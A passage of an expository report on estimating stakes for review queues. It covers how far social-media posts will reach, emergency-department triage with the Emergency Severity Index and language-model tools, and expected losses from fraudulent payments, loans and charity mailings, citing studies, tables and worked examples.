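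The formula for integrity value also takes only one number from the forecast. Haimovich and colleagues derived the variance of a Hawkes forecast as well as its average, so in principle the software could give a range. But that variance covers only chance in who sees and shares the post. It is calculated as if α were correct, and for the flagged post an error in α was enough to change the forecast by a factor of four.

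### How much is chance

Better models may reduce these errors, but some of the error comes from chance. To estimate how much, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. This let them start the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measure how much its audience varied. The average number of new people that each sharer recruited plays the same role as μ.

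In one set of simulations, every post was equally contagious, and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious it was and who had posted it. With contagiousness set to match the average audience on Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between posts, the best possible R² dropped to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because the variation produces more posts that are highly contagious, and their audiences are larger and harder to predict.

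In practice, forecasters have to estimate how contagious a post is. In another simulation, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% lowered R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

These ceilings apply to a simplified world, whereas 0.42 and 0.48 are results on real tweets. Martin and colleagues argue that the practical limit is probably not far above their real results, partly because a user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the features combined. That argument is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out that a quite different kind of information would help. A platform has information that outside researchers lack, since its own software decides what to show in people's feeds. The ceilings also apply only to forecasts made before a post goes out. Once views start arriving, a forecaster can see some of the effects of luck.

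### Whether harmful posts spread in the same way

Most of this evidence comes from posts that stayed up. Moderators had reviewed all 100,000 posts in Facebook's main accuracy test and found that none broke the rules. Cheng and colleagues left out photos that were deleted during the observation period, and both Reddit studies left out posts that moderators had removed. A practical reason is that once a platform removes a post, nobody can observe how many people would have seen it. As a result, researchers have mostly tested reach forecasts on posts that a reviewer would leave alone.

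*What Signals Really Matter for Misinformation Tasks?* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2025) suggests that the difference could matter. The researchers used sets of tweets about news stories that fact-checkers had labeled real or fake, and predicted which stories would be in the top 5% by likes. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a viral story above an ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

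| Tweets observed | AUC for real news | AUC for fake news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.661 |
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.537 |

Using more tweets made forecasts much better for real news but worse for fake news, where they ended up only slightly better than guessing. If this were true of harmful posts in general, it would undermine the method of updating a forecast from early engagement.

It is too early to conclude that. Savatteri and colleagues don't give the number of stories behind this comparison, and the top 5% of a small collection may be only a handful. Reaching the top 5% also took very different numbers of likes for real and fake news, so the two columns measure different tasks. For fake news, the reversal appeared only at the most extreme definition of viral. The result is still a good reason for a platform to check its reach forecasts separately on posts that turn out to break the rules.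 It could compare the forecasts with actual views over the hours before each post was removed.

### Minute one, hour one and day one

Almost none of a discussion is visible in the first minute or two. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much appears early on in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, leaving out discussions that had already finished. Two minutes after the first post on Bluesky, 8.7% of the eventual posts and replies had appeared, and the median discussion consisted of the first post alone. At this stage, a moderator can know whether the account usually attracts a large audience, how large the community is and how severe the possible violation looks. A forecast of 500 views may be a fair average for posts from an ordinary account, but nobody can tell whether a particular post will reach two million. Severity is a better reason than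 predicted reach to review a post this early, because a reviewer can judge severity from the content.

After an hour, the moderator can see how fast the post is spreading, but how much that reveals depends on the community. In r/AMA, a subreddit where people answer questions from other users, 26.7% of the eventual discussion was visible after 60 minutes, compared with 8.3% after 50 minutes in r/Gaming. In the meme study, PR AUC had risen to 0.54 by this point, so the model was far better than chance but still made many mistakes. The moderator can recognize a post that has already spread widely, but can't tell which post a celebrity will share tomorrow. Haimovich and colleagues show a Facebook post that had new bursts of views several days after it appeared.

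After a day, the moderator knows which posts became popular but not how much longer they will stay popular. The median post in Facebook's data took about three days to get 95% of its views. Forecasts made after the first 24 hours had a median error of 57%, compared with 45% for earlier ones, so waiting a day didn't make them more accurate in percentage terms. Waiting also reduces the number of views a review can prevent. If the flagged post has 1.5 million views by then, any reasonable forecast will put it near the front of the queue, but a reviewer who removes it at once can prevent only the last 500,000.

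## Scoring how urgently a patient needs care

A platform can compare its forecast for a post with the views the post eventually gets. An emergency department has no equivalent measure for its patients, because treatment changes what happens to them. Errors in triage, the sorting of arriving patients by acuity (how urgently each needs care), can also stay hidden, because a patient whom a nurse rates too low waits longer for the tests that would reveal the mistake.

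### Four questions and five levels

Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. A nurse answers up to four questions in order:

| Decision point | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately? | If yes, level 1 |
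| B | Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? | If yes, level 2 |
| C | How many types of resources will the patient need before staff can decide on discharge, admission or transfer? | Two or more, level 3; one, level 4; none, level 5 |
| D | Are the patient's vital signs in the high-risk range? | If yes, reconsider the level and raise it if necessary |

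Resources include laboratory tests, X-rays, scans, intravenous fluids and specialist consultations. The nurse counts types of resource, so a blood test and a urine test count as one, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Pills, crutches and tetanus shots don't count.

Levels 1 and 2 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) measure danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 mostly measure expected workload. Expected workload helps a department send simple cases to a fast-track area, and sicker patients do tend to need more tests. But it is only a proxy for urgency, because the number of tests a patient needs doesn't show how much harm an extra hour of waiting would do. ESI also sets no maximum wait for any level, unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

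One of the association's practice cases shows how the questions work together. A 57-year-old comes in after several days of coughing and reports a temperature of 38.3°C the night before. The patient can talk and doesn't need immediate help with breathing, so the answer at point A is no. At point B, the symptoms suggest a viral illness or pneumonia, and nothing yet marks the case as high-risk. The patient will probably need blood tests and a chest X-ray, which count as two resources and put the case at level 3. The nurse then finds that the patient is breathing 26 times a minute, above the adult limit of 20, and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, below the limit of 92%, so the nurse raises the patient to level 2.

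Nurses have to use judgment when applying the limits. In another practice case, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 102, just over the limit of 100, but stays at level 3 because her other signs are normal. A 72-year-old with chronic lung disease and an infected cat bite has an oxygen saturation of 91%, which is normal for her. The nurse should still raise her to level 2, because her fast pulse and breathing could come from the infection, and the steroids she takes can weaken her body's response to it.

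The level assigned to the patient with indigestion who may be having a heart attack depends mostly on point B. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that heart problems can show up as nausea, weakness or fatigue instead of chest pain. A nurse who suspects a heart problem will choose level 2. A nurse who doesn't will expect blood tests and perhaps an electrocardiogram, choose level 3, and may find nothing alarming in the vital signs. The handbook cites research in which nurses were about 43% accurate at point B and 59% accurate in assigning levels overall.

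Crowding can distort the score too. The association says that nurses have tended to assign levels based on how many beds are free, and that colleagues sometimes press them to lower a rating when the department is full. The fifth edition dropped two questions from point B partly for this reason. If staff lower their ratings when beds run out, the records will understate urgency when waits are longest.

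### Checking the scores against later treatment

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. To decide whether each urgency rating was correct, emergency doctors and nurses wrote rules that software could apply to the record of what happened later in the visit.

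| Level assigned | Too low if the patient had | Too high if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two resources and no critical treatment |
| 2 | Lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any critical treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | More than one resource, a hospital admission, or any treatment on the team's list | No resources |
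| 5 | Any resource, admission or listed treatment | (not possible) |

Critical treatments include putting a patient on a ventilator, moving them to intensive care and giving certain emergency drugs. The rules also count a death in the department. In a final check of 200 records, clinicians who hadn't seen the software's results agreed with them 96% of the time.

By these rules, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They rated urgency too low for 3.3% of patients (undertriage) and too high for 28.9% (overtriage). They put 61.4% of all patients at level 3.

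The 3.3% undertriage rate understates how often nurses undertriage critically ill patients, because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who needed a critical treatment, nurses put 65.9% at level 1 or 2 and the rest at level 3 or lower. The study's figures imply that these patients made up only about 3% of visits, so missing a third of them adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. A rule that sent only levels 1 and 2 for early attention would miss that third.

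Among patients who needed lifesaving treatment within the first hour, nurses gave 60.9% a level less urgent than 1. Most of these were at level 2, which still put them near the front of the queue. The 14.1% placed at level 3, 4 or 5 are more worrying.

Some of the errors looked avoidable. Of the patients assigned to level 3, 11,984 turned out to need concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of them took insulin or a similar drug, so an alert based on their medication records could have warned the nurse.

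Some hospitals undertriaged patients three times as often as others, and some overtriaged them two and a half times as often. After adjusting for vital signs, age and other factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. Black men's risks were 41.0% and 9.9% higher than White women's. Because some ratings were too low and others too high, raising every Black patient's rating by a fixed amount wouldn't correct the errors.

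Patients aged 80 or over had about a third less risk of undertriage than those aged 18 to 29. But the Emergency Nurses Association cites studies that found older people were at greater risk. Studies define undertriage differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

These rates all depend on hindsight. Suppose a nurse puts a patient with chest pain at level 2, the electrocardiogram is normal, and the doctor orders nothing else. The patient used one resource, so the rules count the rating as too high, although the nurse was right to worry. A patient who seemed stable on arrival but collapsed two hours later counts as undertriaged. The 32.2% therefore measures how far the ratings fell short of a perfect forecast, which nobody could make when the patient arrived.

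Treatment isn't an independent check on the rating either. Doctors may order more tests because the nurse chose level 3, and those tests then make level 3 look correct. Sax and colleagues note that some emergency doctors can use twice as many resources as others. The researchers didn't measure whether patients with wrong ratings were harmed, and they tested version 4 of ESI, which version 5 has since replaced.

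### Learning from what happened to past patients

To avoid copying nurses' mistakes, developers can train a model on later outcomes instead of nurses' ratings. Hamilton, Strauss and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, describe an early system called e-triage, which its developers built from 172,726 adult visits. It used random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, to estimate three probabilities for each patient:

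- critical care, meaning death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care
- an emergency procedure, meaning surgery within 12 hours of arrival
- admission to hospital

The software then converted the probabilities to five levels. Patients with more than a 15% chance of needing critical care or an emergency procedure went to level 1. A patient with a 20% chance of needing intensive care would therefore go to level 1, whereas software that chose the most likely outcome would rate that patient as less urgent, because the patient probably won't need intensive care.

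Patients rated more urgent by e-triage than by the nurse were five times as likely to need critical care or emergency surgery, and twice as likely to need admission. This suggests that the model detected danger that nurses had missed.

Intensive care admission is an imperfect label for urgency. It depends partly on whether a bed is free. Also, if a nurse spots a severe infection early and prompt treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care, the patient is labeled as not needing it. A model trained on many such records could learn to underrate the urgency of the patients whom fast care helps most.

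*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, covers three emergency departments in one American health system that adopted a later tool of this kind between 2021 and 2023. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival. It recommends an urgency level within seconds and gives the reasons, and the nurse can accept or reject the recommendation.

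The researchers compared the 180 days before and after the tool arrived at each site. Afterwards, 39.7% of patients were at level 3, down from 48.8%, and 35.4% were at level 4 or 5, up from 23.9%. The median visit length fell from 311 minutes to 292. The researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same hospitals. Some of the researchers work for Danaher, which makes the tool.

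These results mainly concern speed and the less urgent patients. By subtraction, the share of patients at level 1 or 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. That could mean fewer false alarms or more missed emergencies, and it's impossible to tell which from the shares alone.

A model at the Mount Sinai health system in New York predicted only whether patients would need admission. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a comparison of the model with more than 500 nurses on nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. The model's predictions were accurate, and adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve them. Such forecasts help a hospital prepare beds, but a patient can need admission without needing a doctor within ten minutes.

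### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

Large language models can rate urgency from a written description, without special training on hospital records. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. People may consult it at home, where no nurse can overrule a bad rating, and may decide whether to see a doctor based on its answer.

Days after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 invented medical scenarios in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote each scenario in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to getting care, and whether the description included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was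 nothing serious. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses. Three doctors set the correct advice in advance.

Half of the responses concerned cases with a single correct answer:

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

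In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The 52% is an average of two very different error rates, 28 of 32 responses for asthma and 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis.

In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it made no such errors in 128 responses. Combining the two tests gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The error rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

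When ChatGPT Health gave wrong advice about asthma, its explanations often contained the evidence against that advice. One described a raised carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". The explanations played this down on the grounds that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health identified the condition correctly but called it mild and recommended care outside hospital, although ketoacidosis is always an emergency.

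Adding test results and vital signs raised accuracy across all the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely by preventing needless referrals for minor illnesses, but it didn't reliably help with emergencies. For the two emergencies, the undertriage rate was 56.2% with the added findings and 46.9% without them. That difference could easily be due to chance, but all five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the description included laboratory results.

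Misleading remarks had a clearer effect, raising the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where doctors considered either of two neighboring levels reasonable. Nearly all the changes stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, though it was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

ChatGPT Health also shows a banner directing people to a suicide crisis line, which works as a simple routing rule for one kind of emergency. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone. When the researchers added normal lab results, it appeared in none of the 16, although those results don't make the patient any safer.

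Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels. In ordinary use, it might have advised an asthma patient to wait but to go to hospital if their breathing got worse. But real users may omit symptoms that the invented cases included. The test covered only the version available in January 2026.

### The pull toward the middle

ChatGPT Health was less accurate at both extremes than in the middle, which suggests a tendency to choose middle levels. Random error would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a system rates patients one level too high 20% of the time and one level too low 20% of the time. It will be right 60% of the time for patients in the middle levels, but 80% of the time at the top and bottom levels, where it can err in only one direction.

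If a system always chooses the most likely outcome, uncertainty can lead it to score urgent patients as less urgent than they are. E-triage avoids this by using a threshold of 15%.

ESI puts many patients in the middle level for a different reason. Anyone who isn't in obvious danger and needs two kinds of tests goes to level 3, which describes many emergency patients. When three in five patients have the same level, staff can't use it to decide which of them should go first.

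Other studies of language models support only part of the pattern. They often find that models overrate the urgency of minor cases, but their results are less consistent on whether models underrate serious ones.

### Real patients and newer models

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven language models the records of 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They compared the models' ESI levels with the ones doctors had assigned, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The measure penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467. As a group, the models tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors had.

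That caution didn't extend to the models' predictions of who needed admission. GPT-5 Thinking wrongly predicted discharge more often than it wrongly predicted admission, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted.

The models also had to choose a destination for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did this best overall. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right patients without false alarms, it scored 0.872 for ophthalmology but only 0.185 for the Shock Room, a category based on severity. The instructions may be part of the problem, because they listed the Shock Room alongside departments such as cardiology, and a patient in danger from a heart attack could reasonably belong to either. The model's score of 0.018 for orthopedics also suggests trouble with the categories.

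Nedos and colleagues treated the doctors' ratings as correct, so their study can't show whether the doctors or a model were right when they disagreed. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, also looked at later outcomes. For each patient, they gave a DeepSeek model the relevant parts of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases. Of 130 patients whose illness proved severe, the system identified 124 (95.4%) and the nurses on duty 117 (90.0%). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital's past records, and nobody acted on the system's ratings.

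The guidelines and past cases mostly reduced false alarms. Without them, the same model rated 28.8% of patients as more urgent than expert nurses did on review, and 1.7% as less urgent. With them, those shares fell to 12.7% and 1.3%.

Models differ greatly in how well they score urgency. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, used 1,057 recorded conversations between Korean nurses and patients. Given the same basic instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 11.4% of the patients at level 3 of Korea's five-level scale, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 90.9%. The recordings included no patients at levels 1 and 2, the most urgent, so they provide no evidence about how well the models score those patients.

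*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, tested six models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers wrote 50 cases in Chinese about problems such as testicular torsion and urinary retention. Half of the cases needed emergency care, and some included misleading reassurance from relatives. Each model answered every case three times in free text.

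Four of the six models recommended emergency care every time it was necessary. Kimi 3.0 failed to do so once in 75 responses and Claude Opus 4.8 five times. Like ChatGPT Health, the models did worse on mild cases, recognizing 51.5% to 87.9% of those that patients could safely watch at home. The two urologists who graded the answers judged 3.1% of all responses dangerous, a category that includes advice that could delay care or lead to unsafe self-treatment.

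The results at the urgent end are far better than those of ChatGPT Health in January. Newer models may be better at triage, but the test was also easier in some ways. It had three urgency levels instead of four, covered one specialty, and let the models answer freely. None of its cases involved asthma or ketoacidosis. A perfect score on 25 emergencies also doesn't rule out frequent errors, since a model that misses one in ten would get all 25 right about 7% of the time.

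### Errors at the urgent end

A queue depends on the score most when a patient can't safely wait. The studies that measured this used very different definitions of an urgent case:

| Study | Urgent cases | Who or what rated them | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sax and colleagues | Patients who needed a critical treatment | Nurses using ESI | 65.9% |
| Wong and Wong | Patients whose illness proved severe | Nurses | 90.0% |
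| Wong and Wong | The same patients | DeepSeek model with guidelines and past cases | 95.4% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Invented cases of asthma and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 48.4% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Invented cases of four textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 100% |
| Cai and colleagues | Invented urological emergencies | Six language models | 93.3% to 100% |

The percentages don't show whether nurses or models perform better. In Hong Kong, more than half of the patients with known outcomes counted as severely ill, compared with about 3% in California, where the definition was much stricter. The invented cases also came with a tidy description of information that a triage nurse would have had to gather in a few minutes.

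The table shows more clearly which emergencies are easy to miss. Language models did well when the symptoms matched a well-known emergency. ChatGPT Health did badly on an asthma attack that was dangerous because it could get worse, in a patient who could still talk. Nurses in California had similar difficulty with patients who seemed stable at triage but later needed critical treatment.

Asking a model the same question again will expose some of these errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same rating in all three attempts for only 78% of the urology cases, and a hospital could send the other 22% to a nurse. Repeating the question wouldn't have worked for the asthma case, because ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in seven of every eight responses. Measuring the patient again is more likely to catch an error like that. Under ESI, a nurse can raise the urgency level of a patient whose condition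 worsens in the waiting room, and a new oxygen reading half an hour later can show a decline that the first reading didn't.

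## Estimating the loss from a payment or a loan

Banks can measure harm in money, and they usually know the amount of a payment or loan before anyone decides whether to review it. This makes their estimators easier to check than a hospital's. But a bank that approves a fraudulent payment or a bad loan rarely loses exactly that amount.

### What a missed fraud costs

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) starts from the simplest assumption, that a missed fraud costs the full amount of the payment. This gives the same moving threshold as before, so the bank should investigate if the probability of fraud is higher than the cost of an investigation divided by the amount of the payment.

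A better estimate would allow for what happens after the fraud:

loss = amount − money recovered + later fraud that stopping this payment would have prevented

Suppose the $90 payment is fraudulent and the bank gets $60 back from the shop. The bank loses $30 and the shop loses $60, so the total loss is still $90. The designers must decide whose losses the estimator should count.

Later fraud can cost far more than the payment itself. A thief may test a stolen card with a small purchase before buying something expensive. Suppose that when a certain kind of $2 charge is fraudulent, the bank goes on to lose an average of $400 more on the same card. The stakes of the charge are then $402. If a review costs $3, the bank should review the charge when the probability of fraud is above about 0.75% (3 ÷ 402). If the bank counted only the $2, it would never review the charge, because the probability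 would have to be above 150% (3 ÷ 2).

The bank should count only the later thefts that a review would prevent. If its software would have blocked the expensive purchase anyway, the test charge has lower stakes. If the thief makes three test charges, catching the first may prevent the whole $400 loss, so the bank shouldn't count that sum three times. Yu and colleagues prove that ranking cases gives the best set for review, but they assume that the benefit of reviewing one case doesn't depend on the others, which isn't true of several charges on one stolen card.

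### The three parts of a loan loss

For a loan, banks usually split the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period, such as a year. Exposure at default is how much the borrower will owe at that point. Loss given default is the share of that debt the bank will not recover.

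Suppose a customer owes $4,000 on a credit card with a limit of $10,000. The bank puts the chance of default over the next year at 3%. Customers in trouble often borrow more before they default, so the bank expects the debt to be $6,000 at default and expects to lose 56% of that. The expected loss is 0.03 × 6,000 × 0.56, or about $101. Using today's balance instead of $6,000 would give about $67.

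If the automated decision is to keep lending, the 3% is the probability that the decision is wrong, and the stakes are $6,000 × 0.56, or $3,360. If a bank enters the expected loss of $101 as the stakes and multiplies it by the probability of error, it counts the 3% twice and ranks the case as if the expected loss were only $3.

Loss given default also depends on how long recovery takes and what it costs. Suppose the customer defaults owing $6,000, and two years later the bank recovers $3,000 after expenses. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that $3,000 was worth $2,479 on the day of the default, so the loss is 58.7% of the debt instead of 50%.

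Errors in the three parts multiply. If each estimate is 20% too low, the expected loss is about half of what it should be (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The default rate and the share of each debt lost can also rise together. *Loss Given Default Prediction Under Measurement-Induced Mixture Distributions* (Marin, 2025) cites research that found banks lose a larger share of each bad debt in recessions, when more borrowers default and assets sell for less. Suppose that in good years 2% of borrowers default and the bank loses 40% of what they owe, while in equally common bad years the figures are 6% and 60%. Multiplying the averages, 4% and 50%, gives an expected loss of 2.0% of lending. The true average is 2.2%, because the high default rate and the high loss rate occur in the same years.

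### A charity that has to guess twice

*Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) describes the general problem of estimating both how likely an outcome is and how much it is worth, when both differ from case to case. The test data came from a charity's mailing list, but the decision has the same form as choosing which payments to review.

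In 1997 the Paralyzed Veterans of America wrote to past donors, and about 5% of them gave. The gifts ranged from $2 to $200, with a median of $13, according to Sebastiani (2000). Each letter cost 68 cents, so the charity should write to a person only if

P(donate) × predicted gift > $0.68

where P(donate) is the probability that the person will give. For someone who would give $13, writing is worthwhile if that probability is above 5.2%. For someone who would give $100, it only has to be above 0.68%.

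Because each person has a different threshold, the probabilities have to be calibrated. Ranking people by how likely they are to give isn't enough. In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan measured how calibration affects profit. One of their models, a naive Bayes classifier, ranked people well, but its probabilities were too extreme. Using them to choose whom to write to made a profit of $9,531 on the test data, less than the $10,560 from writing to everybody.

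The researchers then sorted the people in the training data by the model's score, divided them into ten equal groups, and replaced each score with the share of its group that had donated. This hardly changed the ranking, but it raised the profit to $14,642.

### Learning gift sizes from donors alone

The charity knew how much each donor gave, but not how much the other 95% would have given if they had donated. A model of gift size therefore has to learn from about one person in 20 and make predictions for everyone. Those who gave may differ from those who didn't in ways the records don't show, a problem statisticians call sample selection bias.

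Larger gifts were also less likely. As Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Mining Customer Value*, many likely donors gave a little and a few unlikely ones gave a lot. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of giving $8 and another has a 2% chance of giving $50. Their expected gifts are 80 cents and $1, so both are worth writing to. If the charity assumed that everyone gives $15, it would value them at $1.50 and 30 cents, and would never write to the second.

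These two problems make each other worse, because the model has the least data on the people whose gifts matter most. Suppose wealth makes people more likely to give and makes their gifts larger, but the charity has no record of who is wealthy. Among people whose records suggest they are unlikely to give, the few who gave will tend to be wealthy. A simple regression on donors alone will therefore confuse the effect of the recorded traits on gift size with the effect of who chose to give.

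Zadrozny and Elkan based their solution on a method the economist James Heckman developed for a similar problem. Heckman wanted to predict what wages women would be offered, but had wage data only for women with jobs. The standard version of his method has four steps when applied to the charity.

1. Model who donates, using everyone who received a letter. A probit model adds up a person's characteristics into a score z and converts it to a probability, Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A 10% chance of donating corresponds to a z of −1.28, and a 1% chance to −2.33.

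2. For each donor, calculate the inverse Mills ratio, λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. This measures how strongly unrecorded factors, such as wealth, must have favored giving, on average, among people with that score who gave. It is 1.75 for people with a 10% chance and 2.67 for people with a 1% chance, since the unlikely donors had more to overcome.

3. Fit a regression for gift size to the donors, with λ as an extra variable. Its coefficient shows whether the unrecorded factors that make people give also affect how much they give.

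4. Calculate λ for each person on the new mailing list and use the regression to predict their gift.

Suppose two people's recorded characteristics each contribute $4 to the predicted gift, and the coefficient on λ is $6. If the first person has a 10% chance of donating, λ is about 1.75 and the predicted gift is 4 + 6 × 1.75, or about $14.50. If the second has a 1% chance, the predicted gift is about $20.

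The charity keeps λ in the prediction because it wants to know what people will give if they donate. A bank may instead want to know what it would lose on the kind of applicant it usually declines, but its records show losses only on the loans it approved. It would then calculate λ from the chance of approval, use it when fitting the regression, and leave it out when predicting, so that the estimate applies to all applicants.

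Heckman's method assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a bell curve. It also works much better if the data include a variable that affects whether people give but not how much, such as whether a letter arrived during a holiday. Without such a variable, λ contains nearly the same information as the other variables, and the regression can't reliably separate its effect from theirs.

### How much profit the method made

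Wang and colleagues list the profits from Zadrozny and Elkan's method on a test set of 96,367 people, alongside those from MetaCost, an earlier way of adapting classifiers to unequal costs. Both methods used the same estimates of P(donate). Some came from decision trees, with either each estimate moved toward the overall average or small branches ignored. Others came from the naive Bayes model with ten groups, or from averaging the estimates of these models.

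| Estimate of P(donate) | MetaCost | Zadrozny and Elkan |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, moved toward the average | $12,835 | $14,321 |
| Tree, small branches ignored | $11,283 | $14,161 |
| Naive Bayes in ten groups | $14,113 | $15,094 |
| Average of the two trees | $13,284 | $14,879 |
| Average of all three | $13,515 | $15,329 |

Zadrozny and Elkan's method did better in all five comparisons. By their analysis, a difference has to be at least $1,090 to be statistically significant, and four of the five differences meet that threshold. Their best result also beat the $14,712 made by the winner of a 1998 contest on the same data, but the $617 lead could be due to chance. The totals reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from Heckman's correction.

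Wang and colleagues later made $20,693 with a method that took the size of gifts into account from the start. It looked for combinations of characteristics that were common among donors and rare among other people, and matched each person to the combination that had made the most profit per letter in the past. It dropped combinations that seemed too specific to work for new people. The method selected 23,437 people to receive letters, fewer than half as many as the contest winner, and made 88 cents per letter, compared with the winner's 26 cents.

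Even so, writing only to the 4,873 people who did give would have made $72,776. The best method earned 28% of that.

### Why loss given default is hard to predict

A bank that models losses on bad loans faces a version of the charity's problem, since it sees final losses only for borrowers who defaulted. The losses are also awkward to model because they tend to be either zero or most of the debt. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (Botha, Crewe and colleagues, 2026) covers credit cards at a large South African bank from 2013 to 2025. Among customers who had defaulted and whose cases had ended, about 40% went back to paying, which the paper counts as a loss of zero. The bank wrote off the debts of the other 60% and lost an average of 94.2% of what they owed.

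The average loss over both groups was 55.9% of the debt, but the bank's loss on most customers was not close to that. For a debt of $6,000, a prediction of 55.9% is a predicted loss of $3,354, but the actual loss will usually be either nothing or more than $5,000.

A two-stage model predicts the two outcomes separately:

loss given default = probability of a write-off × share lost if written off

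A bank can predict the share of a debt it will lose by multiplying the chance of a write-off by the share it would lose in a write-off. If it would lose 94% of the debt, an 80% chance of a write-off gives a prediction of 75%, and a 30% chance gives 28%. Botha and colleagues estimated the chance with logistic regression and the share with ordinary regression. With a wide range of inputs, including economic conditions, the first model ranked write-offs above recoveries 83% of the time, compared with 69% for a basic version. The second explained 72% of the variation in the share lost, compared with 3% for the basic version. Both versions used the same kind of regression, so most of the improvement came from better information.

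The product still misses the large group of customers who cause no loss, because the model almost never gives anyone a write-off probability of exactly zero. Botha and colleagues tried to fix this by predicting no loss when the probability is below a cut-off, and the full share lost in a write-off when it is above. This reproduced the two peaks in the data, but it ranked write-offs less well (74% instead of 83%) and was slightly worse at tracking average losses over time. They also point out that a predicted loss of zero would lead the bank to set no money aside, even though a customer who seems likely to recover might not. They slightly prefer the plain product.

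A predicted loss of zero would be even worse in a review queue, because the case would get no priority however likely the decision was to be wrong. Simply multiplying the probability of a loss by its expected size avoids this, and a bank can keep both figures alongside the result. A predicted loss of 28% could mean that the bank will almost certainly lose about a quarter of the debt, or that it has a 30% chance of losing nearly all of it. Staff can tell which from the two figures.

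Botha and colleagues compared the two-stage model with a common industry method called a run-off triangle, which groups customers by the month they defaulted and extends past recovery patterns to recent groups. The run-off triangle tracked actual losses less closely and lagged when they rose between 2015 and 2017. It also gives one estimate for a whole group, so it can't show which customers a reviewer should look at first.

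### When the recorded losses are estimates themselves

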